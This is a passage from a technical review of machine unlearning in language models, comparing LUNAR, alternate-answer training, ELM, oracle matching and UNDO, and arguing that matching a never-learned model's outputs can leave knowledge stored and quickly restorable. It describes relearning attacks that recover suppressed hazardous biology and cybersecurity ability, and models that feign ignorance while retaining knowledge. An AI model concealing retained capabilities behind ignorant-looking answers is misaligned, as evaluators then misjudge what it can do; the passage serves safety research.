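The simplest way to make a language model sound ignorant is to train it to say "I don't know", as Maini and colleagues did with a hundred versions of the phrase. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) argue that stock replies make a poor target because they have little to do with the question and are unlike what the model would normally write, so training has to change the weights more to produce them. In their test with 20 of TOFU's fictitious authors, they trained a model to say "I don't know" and had another language model judge its answers on the forget set. It judged only 65% of them sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 100% for a model that had never learned the forget set.

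Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, get more natural statements of ignorance by using a reaction that the model already has. As *TULIP* describes the method, it relies on reference prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about things that don't exist. The researchers average the model's activations over the reference prompts and over the forget set and take the difference,

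$$\mathbf{r}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{ref}}}[\mathbf{a}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}[\mathbf{a}(x)]$$

where **a**(x) is the activation at a chosen layer. They then train a single matrix in that layer so that activations on the forget set shift by **r**, while activations on the retain set stay put. One test question concerned the date of a contract between two made-up companies. LUNAR replied that it could not determine the date of the contract between them, and named both companies.

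Shen and colleagues want to imitate a retrained model, which they expect to state openly that it cannot answer. But their own retrained model gave a wrong date instead. On a scale that measures how closely an answer resembles a set of stock apologies, the retrained Llama-2-7B scored 0.355 and their method, LUNAR, scored 0.677. Their main score combines overlap with the right answers on the forget set and losses on the retain set, and zero is perfect. LUNAR got 7.8 and the retrained model 34.1, so LUNAR did better than the model it was meant to imitate. Shen and colleagues treat the invented date as a flaw, and a user may well prefer an honest "I cannot determine". That is a reasonable choice for a product, but it means that LUNAR, though well behaved, is not a faithful copy of a model that never saw the contract.

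Mekala and colleagues chose the invented date. They have the original model write five plausible false answers to each question in the forget set, and then train with this loss:

$$\ell_f=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{alt}}|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y_{\text{alt}}|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y|x)}\right)\right]$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, y is the true answer, and $y_{\text{alt}}$ is a false one. Dropping the $y_{\text{alt}}$ term leaves NPO. The added term trains the model to give an alternative answer in place of the true one. With 20 authors to forget, the forget quality was 0.74, so the truth-ratio test did not detect a difference between the unlearned model and one that never learned about them.

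The most telling experiment left out the penalty on the true answer and trained the model only on the false answers. The model still wrote well, and 87% of its answers were sensible. However, its forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly as bad as before unlearning, because the probabilities behind its answers still revealed that it had learned the material.

Mekala and colleagues also measured how much probability each model gives to its own answers. The original model scored 0.99, the never-learned model 0.89 and theirs 0.78, so theirs is less confident than it should be. They consider low confidence an advantage because a developer can use it to filter out false answers. Training on one false answer per question instead of five raised confidence to 0.87, close to the never-learned model's level, but forget quality dropped to 0.06. Tuning the method toward a natural level of confidence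 therefore makes the truth ratio less natural. The researchers leave open whether an unlearned model should admit ignorance or make up answers as a retrained one might.

### Erasure of Language Memory

Gandikota and colleagues complain that most earlier methods specify how to disturb a model but not how it should behave afterwards. Their own method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), starts from a target probability for every possible next token. On their project page, they say that when the erased concept comes up, a model should "act like it has never heard of it".

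#### The target

ELM takes advantage of the fact that a language model's predictions depend on who it takes the writer to be. Technical prose becomes more probable after a prefix such as "This text is written by an expert in the subject" and less probable after one that introduces a novice. Call these prefixes $c_-$ and $c_+$. For a text X, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(c_+|X)}{P(c_-|X)}=\frac{P(X|c_+)}{P(X|c_-)}\cdot\frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

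The left side compares how well the two descriptions fit the text. The last factor is the same for every text, so it makes no difference once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The original model can therefore judge whether a text sounds like an expert or a novice, with no separate classifier. ELM uses this judgment to reweight the original probabilities, one token at a time:

$$P_{\text{target}}(x)\propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x|\text{novice})}{P(x|\text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

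The exponent η sets the strength of the change. Suppose a model considers three answers when asked what the fictitious author Carmen Montenegro writes. All the probabilities in the table are invented.

| | Historical fiction (true) | Romance | Crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | .70 | .20 | .10 |
| With the expert prefix | .80 | .14 | .06 |
| With the novice prefix | .40 | .35 | .25 |
| Novice divided by expert | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.17 |
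| Target at η = 1 | .28 | .39 | .33 |
| Target at η = 2 | .06 | .40 | .55 |

For η = 1, multiplying the first row by the fourth gives .35, .50 and .42, which are then divided by their sum. The true answer's probability becomes .28, lower than the .40 it has with the novice prefix. This happens because the formula starts from the original model and moves away from the expert, rather than copying the novice, so it can go past the novice. At η = 2 the true answer is by far the least likely of the three. There is no reason to expect that ranking from a model that was never trained on text about Carmen Montenegro.

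In their experiments, Gandikota and colleagues set η to 500 because weaker settings erased less. Taken literally, the formula then makes "crime" more than 10¹¹⁰ times as likely as "romance" and gives the true answer almost no probability. With an exponent that large, the original probabilities hardly matter, and nearly all the weight goes to the token whose probability rises by the largest factor from expert to novice. A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and the one with the highest ratio may not fit the sentence.

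#### The losses and the adapters

Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{fluency}}$$

The erase loss is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the target on text from the forget set. Cross-entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts another, so lowering it pulls the model toward the target. For the WMDP subjects, the forget set consisted of 5,000 short excerpts on biology and 1,000 on computer security. The retain loss is the same measure on unrelated text, with the original model's predictions as the target.

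These two losses apply only to text the model didn't write. In use, a model has to continue its own text, and a small model trained with the erase loss soon became incoherent when it did. For the fluency loss, Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the forget set, generate a continuation from the reweighted probabilities, and train the model to write that continuation. They describe the ideal as a model that never encountered the concept in pretraining. Yet before generating the continuation, they add a stock reply to the prompt, which says that the concept is harmful and suggests a more enjoyable topic. They then train the model only on the words after this reply.

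ELM keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, which are pairs of thin matrices whose product is added to a weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-4 adapter has 32,768 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. The researchers put adapters in layers 4 to 7 because earlier studies had located factual knowledge in the early and middle layers, and changes there erased the most knowledge. When they trained these layers in full instead, Zephyr-7B's biology score on WMDP fell further than with adapters, to 25.4%, but its MMLU score also fell to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with adapters.

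### Scores and fluency

The table gives some of the main results. For reverse perplexity, Llama-3.1-8B scored up to 500 tokens of each free-form answer to a WMDP question. Lower values are supposed to mean more fluent text.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
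| | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Original | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Original | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |
| | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.7 | 27.5 | 78.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3-70B | Original | 82.4 | 54.8 | 77.7 | 2.8 |
| | ELM | 33.7 | 28.2 | 75.2 | 4.8 |
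| | ELM, no fluency loss | 32.1 | 28.0 | 75.7 | 4.3 |

The fairest comparison is on Zephyr-7B, because Gandikota and colleagues used the RMU model that RMU's developers had published. ELM and RMU score almost the same on WMDP, and RMU keeps slightly more general knowledge. ELM's one clear advantage is better prose, although its text is still noticeably harder to predict than the original model's.

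On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ELM erases much more than RMU and does less damage to general knowledge. RMU looks better on fluency, with a lower perplexity than even the original model. However, the researchers ran RMU on this model with the settings that had worked best on a related one, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap in erasure.

ELM's biology scores are also similar across models. The four original models score between 64.4 and 82.7%, and after ELM they score between 29.7 and 33.7%. Models that had never learned the material should vary more, since a larger model has more general biology to guess from. The scores are also lower than the roughly 40% of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. This is weak evidence that ELM pushes every model toward random guessing rather than toward how that model would have answered if it had never learned the material.

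#### The fluency loss

Gandikota and colleagues removed one loss at a time and retrained Zephyr-7B to see what each loss contributes. They also tried replacing the targets for the erase and fluency losses with random ones.

| Version of ELM | WMDP biology | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 29.7 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| Without the erase loss | 64.8 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| Without the retain loss | 24.3 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
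| Without the fluency loss | 27.6 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
| Random erase and fluency targets | 51.3 | 58.4 | 9.5 |

Without the fluency loss, the biology score is 27.6% and the text is close to gibberish. Adding the loss lowers perplexity from 29.8 to 11.0. The biology score is then slightly higher, at 29.7%, but with 1,273 questions a difference of two points could easily be chance. The fluency loss improved the writing but did not erase any more biology knowledge.

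The version without the erase loss shows even more clearly that training a model how to write need not remove its knowledge. Its training included the fluent, topic-changing continuations, but it still answered 64.8% of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, as many as the original.

Gandikota and colleagues conclude from tests on Llama-3-8B that putting too much weight on the fluency loss weakens erasure. With no fluency loss, the biology score was 28% and perplexity was 22.3. At a weight of 0.5 they were 34% and 8.3, and at 1.5 they were 39% and 12.0. The higher scores are nearer to those of the filtered models. But the experiment cannot show whether the model had become better at imitating a model that never learned the biology or had simply kept more of its own knowledge, because there was no Llama trained without that material to compare it with.

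The two largest models produced fluent text without the loss. Gandikota and colleagues suggest that bigger models predict more precisely what an expert or a novice would write, so the reweighted target is already coherent.

#### Weaknesses of reverse perplexity

All of this relies on perplexity, a measure with known faults. Mekala and colleagues tried it and dropped it because it rewards the repetitive nonsense that a model can produce when it always picks the most likely next token. In ELM's ablation, for example, the version with random targets has a perplexity of 9.5, better than the full method's 11.0. Its printed sample answer is the non-word "crefactor" repeated over and over, with numbers in between.

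The choice of the second model also affects perplexity. Llama-3.1-8B is closely related to three of the models that Gandikota and colleagues tested, so it may predict their text better than text from Zephyr or Qwen. This makes perplexities hard to compare across model families.

The measure also doesn't take the question into account. When Gandikota and colleagues replaced the generated continuations with random encyclopedia text, the model answered a question about viruses with a remark about not wanting to debate abortion. Its perplexity was 13.1, only slightly worse than complete ELM's.

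Finally, nobody knows what the right value is. Lower counts as better, but a model that never learned virology might write prose that is more or less predictable than the original's. For TOFU, where a never-learned model exists, Mekala and colleagues use a classifier to estimate how likely each answer is to be gibberish, then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to see whether the unlearned and never-learned models differ. The goal is therefore to match the never-learned model's gibberish scores rather than minimize them. With 20 authors to forget, the test found no significant difference for their method (p = 0.92) but a significant one for NPO (p ≈ 10⁻¹³).

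### A novice portrayed by a model that knows

Even a model that matched ELM's target perfectly would differ from one that had never learned the subject. The target is computed from the predictions of the original model, which did learn it, and those predictions differ most between the expert and novice prefixes where there is knowledge to remove. If the model had never learned about Carmen Montenegro, its predictions would be similar under both prefixes, the ratio would be close to 1, and the formula would leave the probabilities almost unchanged. The size of the changes therefore roughly indicates what the original model had learned.

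Such a map is incompatible with removal as Deeb and Roger define it. If a model gives every year except 1948 for the founding of the World Health Organization, the date can still be inferred from its answers. ELM's average scores stay above 25%, so it doesn't avoid the right option in general, but it could still do so on particular questions.

A model that knows a subject can also exaggerate its ignorance when it pretends not to. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which uses prompting and filters and leaves the weights unchanged, includes answers in which Llama-2-7B-chat pretends not to know Harry Potter. The model describes itself blinking innocently, giggling nervously and winking, and insists that it has never heard of a magical device for time travel. The paper presents these as examples of correct unlearning, and they do withhold the facts, but they don't read like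 answers from a model unfamiliar with the subject.

ELM's sample answers have the same problem in a milder form. Gandikota and colleagues print one reply to a question about how two families of viruses differ in ways that matter for vaccines. The reply begins with convincing ignorance ("Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant"), but two sentences later it calls the topic "too dangerous to pursue". A model never trained on the subject would have no basis for calling it dangerous, and a question about vaccines gives little hint of danger. So the model has recognized the topic, or has at least learned to change the subject when asked questions of this sort.

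In another sample, the question is about a protein of the Epstein–Barr virus, a common human virus. The ELM model's answer suggests something "more fun and carefree", moves on to computer viruses, and then questions whether "the novice writer" really doesn't know about the virus. The answer includes the novice from the training prefix as a character.

The warnings probably come from the stock reply used in the fluency training, which calls the concept harmful before the model starts writing. Gandikota and colleagues say that developers can change this behavior by rewording the prompt, so the reweighted target doesn't make the warnings unavoidable. A neutral stock reply, or none, might well make the model's ignorance more convincing, but the researchers don't report testing this. As published, the method has two conflicting goals, which are to make the model behave as if it had never learned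 the concept and to have it tell the user that the concept is harmful.

Their case for the target is mainly practical. A target built from the model's own judgment needs no retrained model or outside classifier, and it defines success in advance. In the abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version, Gandikota and colleagues claim near-random scores on the erased subjects, coherent text, and resistance to adversarial attacks. ELM lowered the Harry Potter quiz score from 66.4% to 38.3%, much further than Eldan and Russinovich's model did, with equally fluent text. ELM is better than both earlier methods at lowering scores while keeping sentences intact.

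Gandikota and colleagues report several limits of ELM. It somewhat damages the model's knowledge of neighboring subjects, and they expect more trouble where concepts are closely connected. The model's text is sometimes fluent but makes little sense, and they think the reweighting may be too aggressive. They warn that a model could keep harmful knowledge that their measures don't detect, which might give developers a false sense of safety. They tested ELM only in English, and the Harry Potter model had also seemed to forget when tested in English.

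## Whether matching a never-learned model's outputs removes the knowledge

ELM and its predecessors train toward substitutes for a never-learned model's outputs, so their faults may come from those targets rather than from imitation itself. Suppose a developer had a real never-learned model of the same size and could see its output on any prompt. The developer could then train the original model until its outputs matched. If the knowledge survived even this, a better target would not fix methods that work by tuning outputs.

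Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this with small models in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* and found that the knowledge survived. They trained the original model until its outputs almost matched those of a model that had never learned the subject. With further training, it regained the subject much faster than the never-learned model picked it up.

### How close the outputs can get

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, had already shown with image classifiers that oracle matching works very well as imitation. A never-learned model's error differs from picture to picture. A removed photo that resembles many of the remaining training photos should stay easy to classify, while an unusual one should become hard. When they tracked SCRUB during training, different pictures reached the right error level at different times and then overshot it. No single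 stopping point suits every picture, so rewinding to the point where the average error is right still leaves some pictures at the wrong level.

Oracle matching gives each picture its own target:

$$\ell(\theta)=\sum_{x\in F\cup R'}\left\|f_x(\theta)-f_x(\theta_R)\right\|^2$$

Here $f_x(\theta)$ is the logits that a model with weights θ gives picture x, $\theta_R$ is the weights of the never-learned model, F is the forget set, and R′ is a random sample of the retain set. Once the two models give a picture the same logits, its term is zero and no longer changes the weights, so overshooting is rare.

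The researchers compared 100 unlearned classifiers with 100 retrained ones. For each picture, they estimated the KL divergence between the two groups' margins, which measure how strongly a classifier prefers the right label to the others. Oracle matching came close to the retrained group on forgotten, retained and new pictures, using less than 5% of the computation of full retraining. Retraining from scratch needed more than 60% of a full run to do as well on the forget set. A sample of retained pictures equal to about 4% of the training data was enough to guide the matching.

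#### Predicting the target

A developer who already had the never-learned model would simply deploy it. Georgiev and colleagues therefore predict its outputs with a *datamodel*, a formula that estimates how a model's output on one picture depends on which examples were in its training data. To fit the formula, they train many models on random subsets of the data and run a regression. The coefficient $\beta_i(x)$ estimates how much training example i adds to the output on picture x. The predicted output of a never-learned model is then

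$$h(x)=f_x(\theta_{\text{orig}})-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

Suppose the original classifier has a margin of 6 on a photo of a horse, and the forget set contains that photo and two similar ones, with coefficients of 2.5, 1.0 and 0.5. The predicted margin is 6 − (2.5 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 2. Subtracting only the photo's own coefficient would give 3.5. In the experiments, this shortcut did no harm when the forget set was chosen at random, because random pictures are mostly unrelated. It did worse on sets of related pictures, which are the kind people would ask a developer to remove.

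Training on predicted outputs worked nearly as well as training on true ones. Georgiev and colleagues treat the computation needed for the predictions as a one-time step and leave it out of their comparison with retraining. They fitted their datamodels to between 1,000 and 40,000 trained classifiers. A faster estimator needed about a thousandth of the computation and gave worse but still useful results. Pretraining a large language model a thousand times is impractical, so the outputs of such models can't be predicted this way.

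These scores all measure outputs. Georgiev and colleagues infer from their success that a model whose weights are close to the original's can predict like a retrained one. This is good for efficiency, but a small change to the weights may leave most of what they encoded in place. One reason they give for changing the weights, instead of correcting each output with the formula, is that a developer may want to share the model for further fine-tuning, but that fine-tuning would bring back leftover knowledge.

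### The match followed by retraining

Lee and colleagues trained their models from scratch to get both an original and a never-learned version. They used scaled-down versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, in two settings.

| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| To keep | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| To forget | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
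| Training of the original | 1 billion tokens of each language | 1,000 steps on all four operations, mixed with English text |
| Training of the never-learned model | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps without multiplication and division, with more English text |
| Relearning, 500 steps | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens |
| Measure | Prediction error on new text | Accuracy on new problems |

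The arithmetic questions were equations and simple word problems about marbles or cookies. The original model answered about 87% of the multiplication and division problems correctly.

They then trained the original model to match the never-learned one, using the KL divergence between the two models' predictions as the loss. The training text covered both what the model should keep and what it should forget. Matching took a full pass through the pretraining text in the language setting and 1,000 steps in the arithmetic setting, as many as pretraining had taken there. The divergence fell close to zero in both settings.

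As a control, Lee and colleagues trained a model with random starting weights to match the never-learned model's outputs in the same way. The control also processed the Korean text during matching, so if that exposure were enough to make a model relearn Korean quickly, the control would learn it quickly too.

Finally, the team gave all three models the same 500 steps of training on the forgotten subject. They ran this at ten learning rates, the largest a thousand times the smallest, and at every check used the result from the rate that worked best for an attacker. The matched original learned much faster than the other two, both in this worst case and at each learning rate. The control and the never-learned model learned at nearly the same slow pace. For the language models, the 8 million tokens of Korean were less than 1% of the original's pretraining tokens.

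Even the model that never learned arithmetic reached about 50% under this treatment, so the difference is in how quickly the ability appears rather than whether it appears. Lee and colleagues conclude that training can drastically change a model's behavior while leaving its underlying capabilities intact.

### Equal outputs, different weights

A toy model shows how this can happen. Imagine a model that holds 100 separate facts and computes

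$$y=g\,(k\cdot x)$$

The input x is a list of 100 numbers, with a 1 in the position of the fact being asked about and 0 everywhere else. The list k stores one number per fact, and the gate g multiplies the number retrieved from k. The right answer to every question is 1, so the original model has g = 1 and every entry of k equal to 1.

The suppressed model has k intact and g = 0, while the never-learned model has g = 1 and every entry of k equal to 0. Both answer 0 to every question, so no one can tell them apart by asking questions, even repeatedly.

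Train each of them for one step on fact number i, with the loss $\tfrac12(y-1)^2$. The gradients are

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial g}=(y-1)\,k_i\qquad\qquad\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial k_i}=(y-1)\,g$$

Since y is 0 in both models, a step of size 1 adds $k_i$ to the gate and g to the stored fact.

| | Before | The step changes | Facts right afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | g = 0, k all ones | g from 0 to 1 | 100 |
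| Never-learned | g = 1, k all zeros | one entry of k from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The suppressed model recovers 99 facts that the training step did not include. Its outputs had not revealed these facts because the gate multiplied them all by zero.

The toy model also suggests why training would end at the gate instead of emptying the storage. Start from the original and train it to output 0 on all 100 facts, as the never-learned model does. The loss is $\tfrac12\sum_i (g k_i)^2$, and at the start its gradient is 100 for g and only 1 for each entry of k, because every fact passes through the gate. If the steps are very small, the quantity

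$$g^2-\sum_i k_i^2$$

stays constant throughout. It begins at 1 − 100 = −99. Training stops when every output is 0, and with this constraint that requires g = 0 and $\sum_i k_i^2=99$. Each stored fact ends at √0.99, or about 0.995. A perfect match has removed half a percent of the knowledge, and since the gradient is now zero, more matching will remove no more.

The same training does the opposite when it starts from fresh weights. If g starts at 1 and each entry of k starts at a small number such as 0.01, the constant is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, so training drives k to zero and leaves g at about 0.995. The two runs differ only in their starting weights. They have the same loss and target, and both end in a perfect match.

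Real networks have no single gate, and real unlearned models behave in less clear-cut ways. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) describes a close parallel to the 99 returning facts, in which further training on text without certain key words led models to produce those words again. In one test, the training text named Harry Potter characters close to Hermione but not Hermione herself. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and became harder as unlearning went further. In the toy model, extra training after the match would make no difference, so heavier unlearning must do something besides closing a gate, and it may well just damage the model.

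### The argument and its weak points

The case against output matching has four premises:

1. The matched original and the never-learned model behave alike.
2. The matched original relearns the subject much faster.
3. It does so because its weights still store much of the subject.
4. Larger models and narrower subjects would give the same result.

The relearning curves support the faster relearning directly, in two settings and at every learning rate. The other premises need more argument.

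#### Agreement on sampled text

Lee and colleagues measured agreement as an average over sampled text, which can hide exceptions. If two models differ by 5 nats per token on one passage in 10,000 and agree perfectly elsewhere, the average divergence is 0.0005 nats per token. (A difference of 1 nat in log-probability is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.) The matched original might therefore still show its knowledge of Korean on kinds of text the sample hardly covered.

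Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, found such gaps when a match covers only a few phrasings. They taught invented facts to nine small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, using different random seeds to produce 45 cases. For each case they also trained a counterpart that never saw the facts to be forgotten. They then tried several unlearning methods, including one close to oracle matching, which pulls the model's predictions on the forget set back to those of the base model before it was taught the facts.

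Many of the resulting models looked adequate next to their retrained counterpart on phrasings from the training. On new paraphrases of the same facts, these models' prediction error averaged 2.82 nats below the never-learned level, which corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. A statistical test on the paraphrases found leftover knowledge in 77 to 87% of the models from methods that use a loss on outputs, including the method close to oracle matching.

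Yang and Yeung measured how much results vary between retrainings. For 90% of facts, two independent retrainings differed by at most 0.93 nats. A gap of 2.82 nats is well beyond that, but in the noisiest family of models the same figure was 2.92, so the gap is less notable there.

This makes "behaves identically" too strong a description of the models in the Korean experiment. But Lee and colleagues matched their models on a large amount of varied text rather than a handful of phrasings, and their control, matched on the same text, relearned slowly. The toy model also shows that matching outputs on every possible input would still not be enough to remove the knowledge. And if small gaps in the match do explain part of the result, developers face much the same problem, because they too can only match outputs on a finite sample.

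#### Speed as a sign of stored knowledge

Fast relearning is indirect evidence that the matched model still stores Korean. The original model was pretrained before matching, while the control had only the matching. Long training on any two languages may make a model learn another faster. A control pretrained on English and Spanish before the same matching would help show whether the speed comes from stored Korean or from a general readiness to learn. The form of the weights also affects how fast a model learns, as Rosati and colleagues found with filtered models.

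The evidence that knowledge remained would be stronger if further training brought back facts it did not include, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment. The Korean experiment can't test this, because Korean text teaches Korean to any model. It shows that the matched original had a head start. Stored Korean is the most natural explanation, but the experiment does not measure how much remained. The head start matters for safety whatever its cause, because an attacker needs less training to restore the ability.

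#### Small models and half the data

The largest model in the matching experiment had 300 million parameters, and Korean made up half the original language model's training data. Hazardous biology is a far smaller share of the web. A model may learn a rarer subject less deeply, making it easier for matching to remove, as seems to happen with facts from a short round of fine-tuning. Or the subject may be harder to remove, because it shares more of its vocabulary and reasoning with material the model must keep.

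Korean is also unusually easy to separate from English. Because it has its own script, a network can detect it from a single character, which makes something like a gate easy to learn. Virology shares its words and sentence forms with the rest of biology, so matching might have to change more of the network there, but the Korean result doesn't show whether it would. The 6.9-billion-parameter models that O'Brien and colleagues trained with and without hazardous biology would make a good pair for repeating the experiment at a more realistic scale.

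#### Claims from 2026 that point the other way

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) uses auxiliary models to correct a model's outputs and can also distill the corrected outputs into a single model. On TOFU's fictitious authors, the distilled model matched one retrained without the forgotten data in a test that samples many answers to each question and checks whether any leak the forgotten information. The paper presents this as a sign that distillation does more than apply a brittle surface correction. Repeated sampling can rule out a model that only ranks the forgotten answer below a few alternatives, but not one that still holds the knowledge and blocks it on every try.

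*SHRED* (2026) claims resilience to relearning. The method trains a model toward its own predictions after lowering the logits of unwanted tokens, and the paper argues that this leads to a stable end point. Because the training works through outputs and starts from weights that hold the knowledge, a strong enough result would be a counterexample to Lee and colleagues. The model would have to relearn about as slowly as a never-learned one, even against an attacker free to choose the learning rate, rather than just resist one attack for longer than other unlearned models do.

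### Why fresh weights lose the knowledge

The control in the Korean experiment learned the right outputs just by copying a teacher, and it had none of the hidden ability, which suggested a remedy. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Developers don't have a never-learned model to use as the teacher, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary unlearned model instead. Their method, Unlearn-and-Distill, first suppresses the subject in one model and then trains a randomly initialized model to imitate the suppressed one.

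The researchers tried three ways of suppressing the subject: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every token equal probability on forget-set text. In the language setting, MaxEnt raised the prediction error on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4 nats per token, about the same as guessing at random from the whole vocabulary. The error on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

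Before distillation, all of the unlearned models relearned the targeted knowledge quickly. Afterward, they relearned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never learned it. The developer needs labels for less than 0.01% of the training data to do the unlearning, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

The student receives only outputs from its teacher. Distillation uses Korean text throughout, but the loss rewards the student for matching the teacher's predictions on that text rather than for predicting the next Korean word. If the teacher gives every token an equal probability, its predictions convey no Korean grammar or facts, so any knowledge of Korean left in its weights does not reach the student.

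A model trained only on English would hardly treat all tokens as equally likely when it meets Korean text, since it has seen numerals and punctuation and would recognize repetition. The student that learned from MaxEnt therefore doesn't behave quite like a never-learned model, yet it resists relearning much better than the original model, which did behave like one. Faithful imitation is thus neither sufficient for removal nor necessary for something close to it.

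#### What outputs can carry

Distillation removes only the knowledge that is missing from the teacher's outputs. In arithmetic, RMU produced a poor teacher. Its accuracy was about 62% on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the forgotten operations, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt. The student distilled from the RMU teacher relearned faster than the other students, but still more slowly than its teacher. Distillation also clearly failed in a setting with simple children's stories. The team unlearned a model's ability to tell stories involving trees and distilled the result into a small student, which remained vulnerable to relearning.

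Training toward ELM's target or on false answers, which are both meant to produce plausible answers, can leave traces of the true answer in a model's probabilities. A student that copies those probabilities could learn the true answer from them, so a teacher that gives bland answers may be safer to distill than one that gives convincing answers.

In a personal essay, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, the paper's first author links the result to research on subliminal learning. In that research, a student model can pick up its teacher's traits from training data that seem unrelated to them, but only if both models started from the same weights. Fresh weights contain no knowledge at the start, and because they differ from the teacher's starting weights, they also make it harder for the student to pick up hidden knowledge while copying the teacher's outputs.

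### UNDO and the price of removal

Starting over with random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the suppressed model only partly before distillation. They call the method UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. It computes the student's starting weights as

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

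N is random noise like that used for a new network's starting weights, α sets how much of the suppressed model to destroy, and β scales the noise. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the suppressed model, and with α and β both at 1 it starts from scratch. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a common choice in the experiments, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives noise at 6% of the usual size. The student then trains to imitate the suppressed model until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

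The team scored robustness as the share of the distance that UNDO covers between a merely suppressed model, at 0, and a never-learned model, at 1:

$$\frac{P_{\text{UNDO}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}{P_{\text{never-learned}}-P_{\text{suppressed}}}$$

P is performance on the forgotten subject after relearning. Larger values of α made the model more robust but slower to repair. For Korean, the tradeoff was roughly even, and α = 0.2 already gave some benefit. For arithmetic, values below 0.55 had little effect. The shrinking mattered more than the noise, and setting β to zero could also work.

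At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a never-learned model using 60 to 80% of the computation needed for retraining. That figure counts only UNDO's own training steps. With the original model's training included, the total is higher than if the developer had filtered the data in the first place. UNDO still saves computation for a developer who discovers the problem late, but it needs far more than people once hoped unlearning would, which was almost none.

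The test on WMDP shows what happens when the repair is too short. Here Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, which Google had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and could afford to distill on only 300 million, or 0.015% of that amount. Heavy damage was then beyond repair:

| α (with β = 0) | MMLU after distillation (percent correct) |
|---|---|
| 0, the original model | 55 |
| 0.25 | 49 |
| 0.35 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 25 |

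Guessing gives a score of about 25% on MMLU. Lee and colleagues settled for α = 0.25, which lowered the models' MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. UNDO made models unlearned with MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to a range of relearning attacks, on both biology and cybersecurity. But its trade-off between resistance and general knowledge was about as good as that of other methods designed to resist relearning, whereas in the small settings it had been clearly better.

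The researchers blame the short distillation. In the language setting, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took about 35% of its pretraining data. The same share for Gemma would be 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. They expect large companies to manage this, which is plausible, but these results don't show whether the robustness seen at 100 million parameters would carry over to larger models.

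The essay by the paper's first author draws a stronger conclusion, that robust unlearning after training "may not be achievable at all, at least not efficiently". On this view, a network learns weights that serve many purposes rather than storing each ability separately, so removing one ability means rebuilding a shared structure. This takes more work the more of the structure has to change. Removal requires enough damage to the network, but even that doesn't guarantee it, so a developer would still have to check that the ability does not return.

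The essay acknowledges that it has no formal argument for this. The matching experiment tests only training on outputs, and methods that edit weights directly might do better. Yang and Yeung tried two of these. One subtracts the change in weights that learning the forgotten facts produced, and the other resets selected weights. Both made the forgetting extend to new paraphrases, which training on outputs mostly failed to do, but they also damaged what the models should have kept. These results, from models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, fit the claim that removing knowledge causes such damage, but they don't show that the damage must always be large.

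## What can be found in a model whose answers look ignorant

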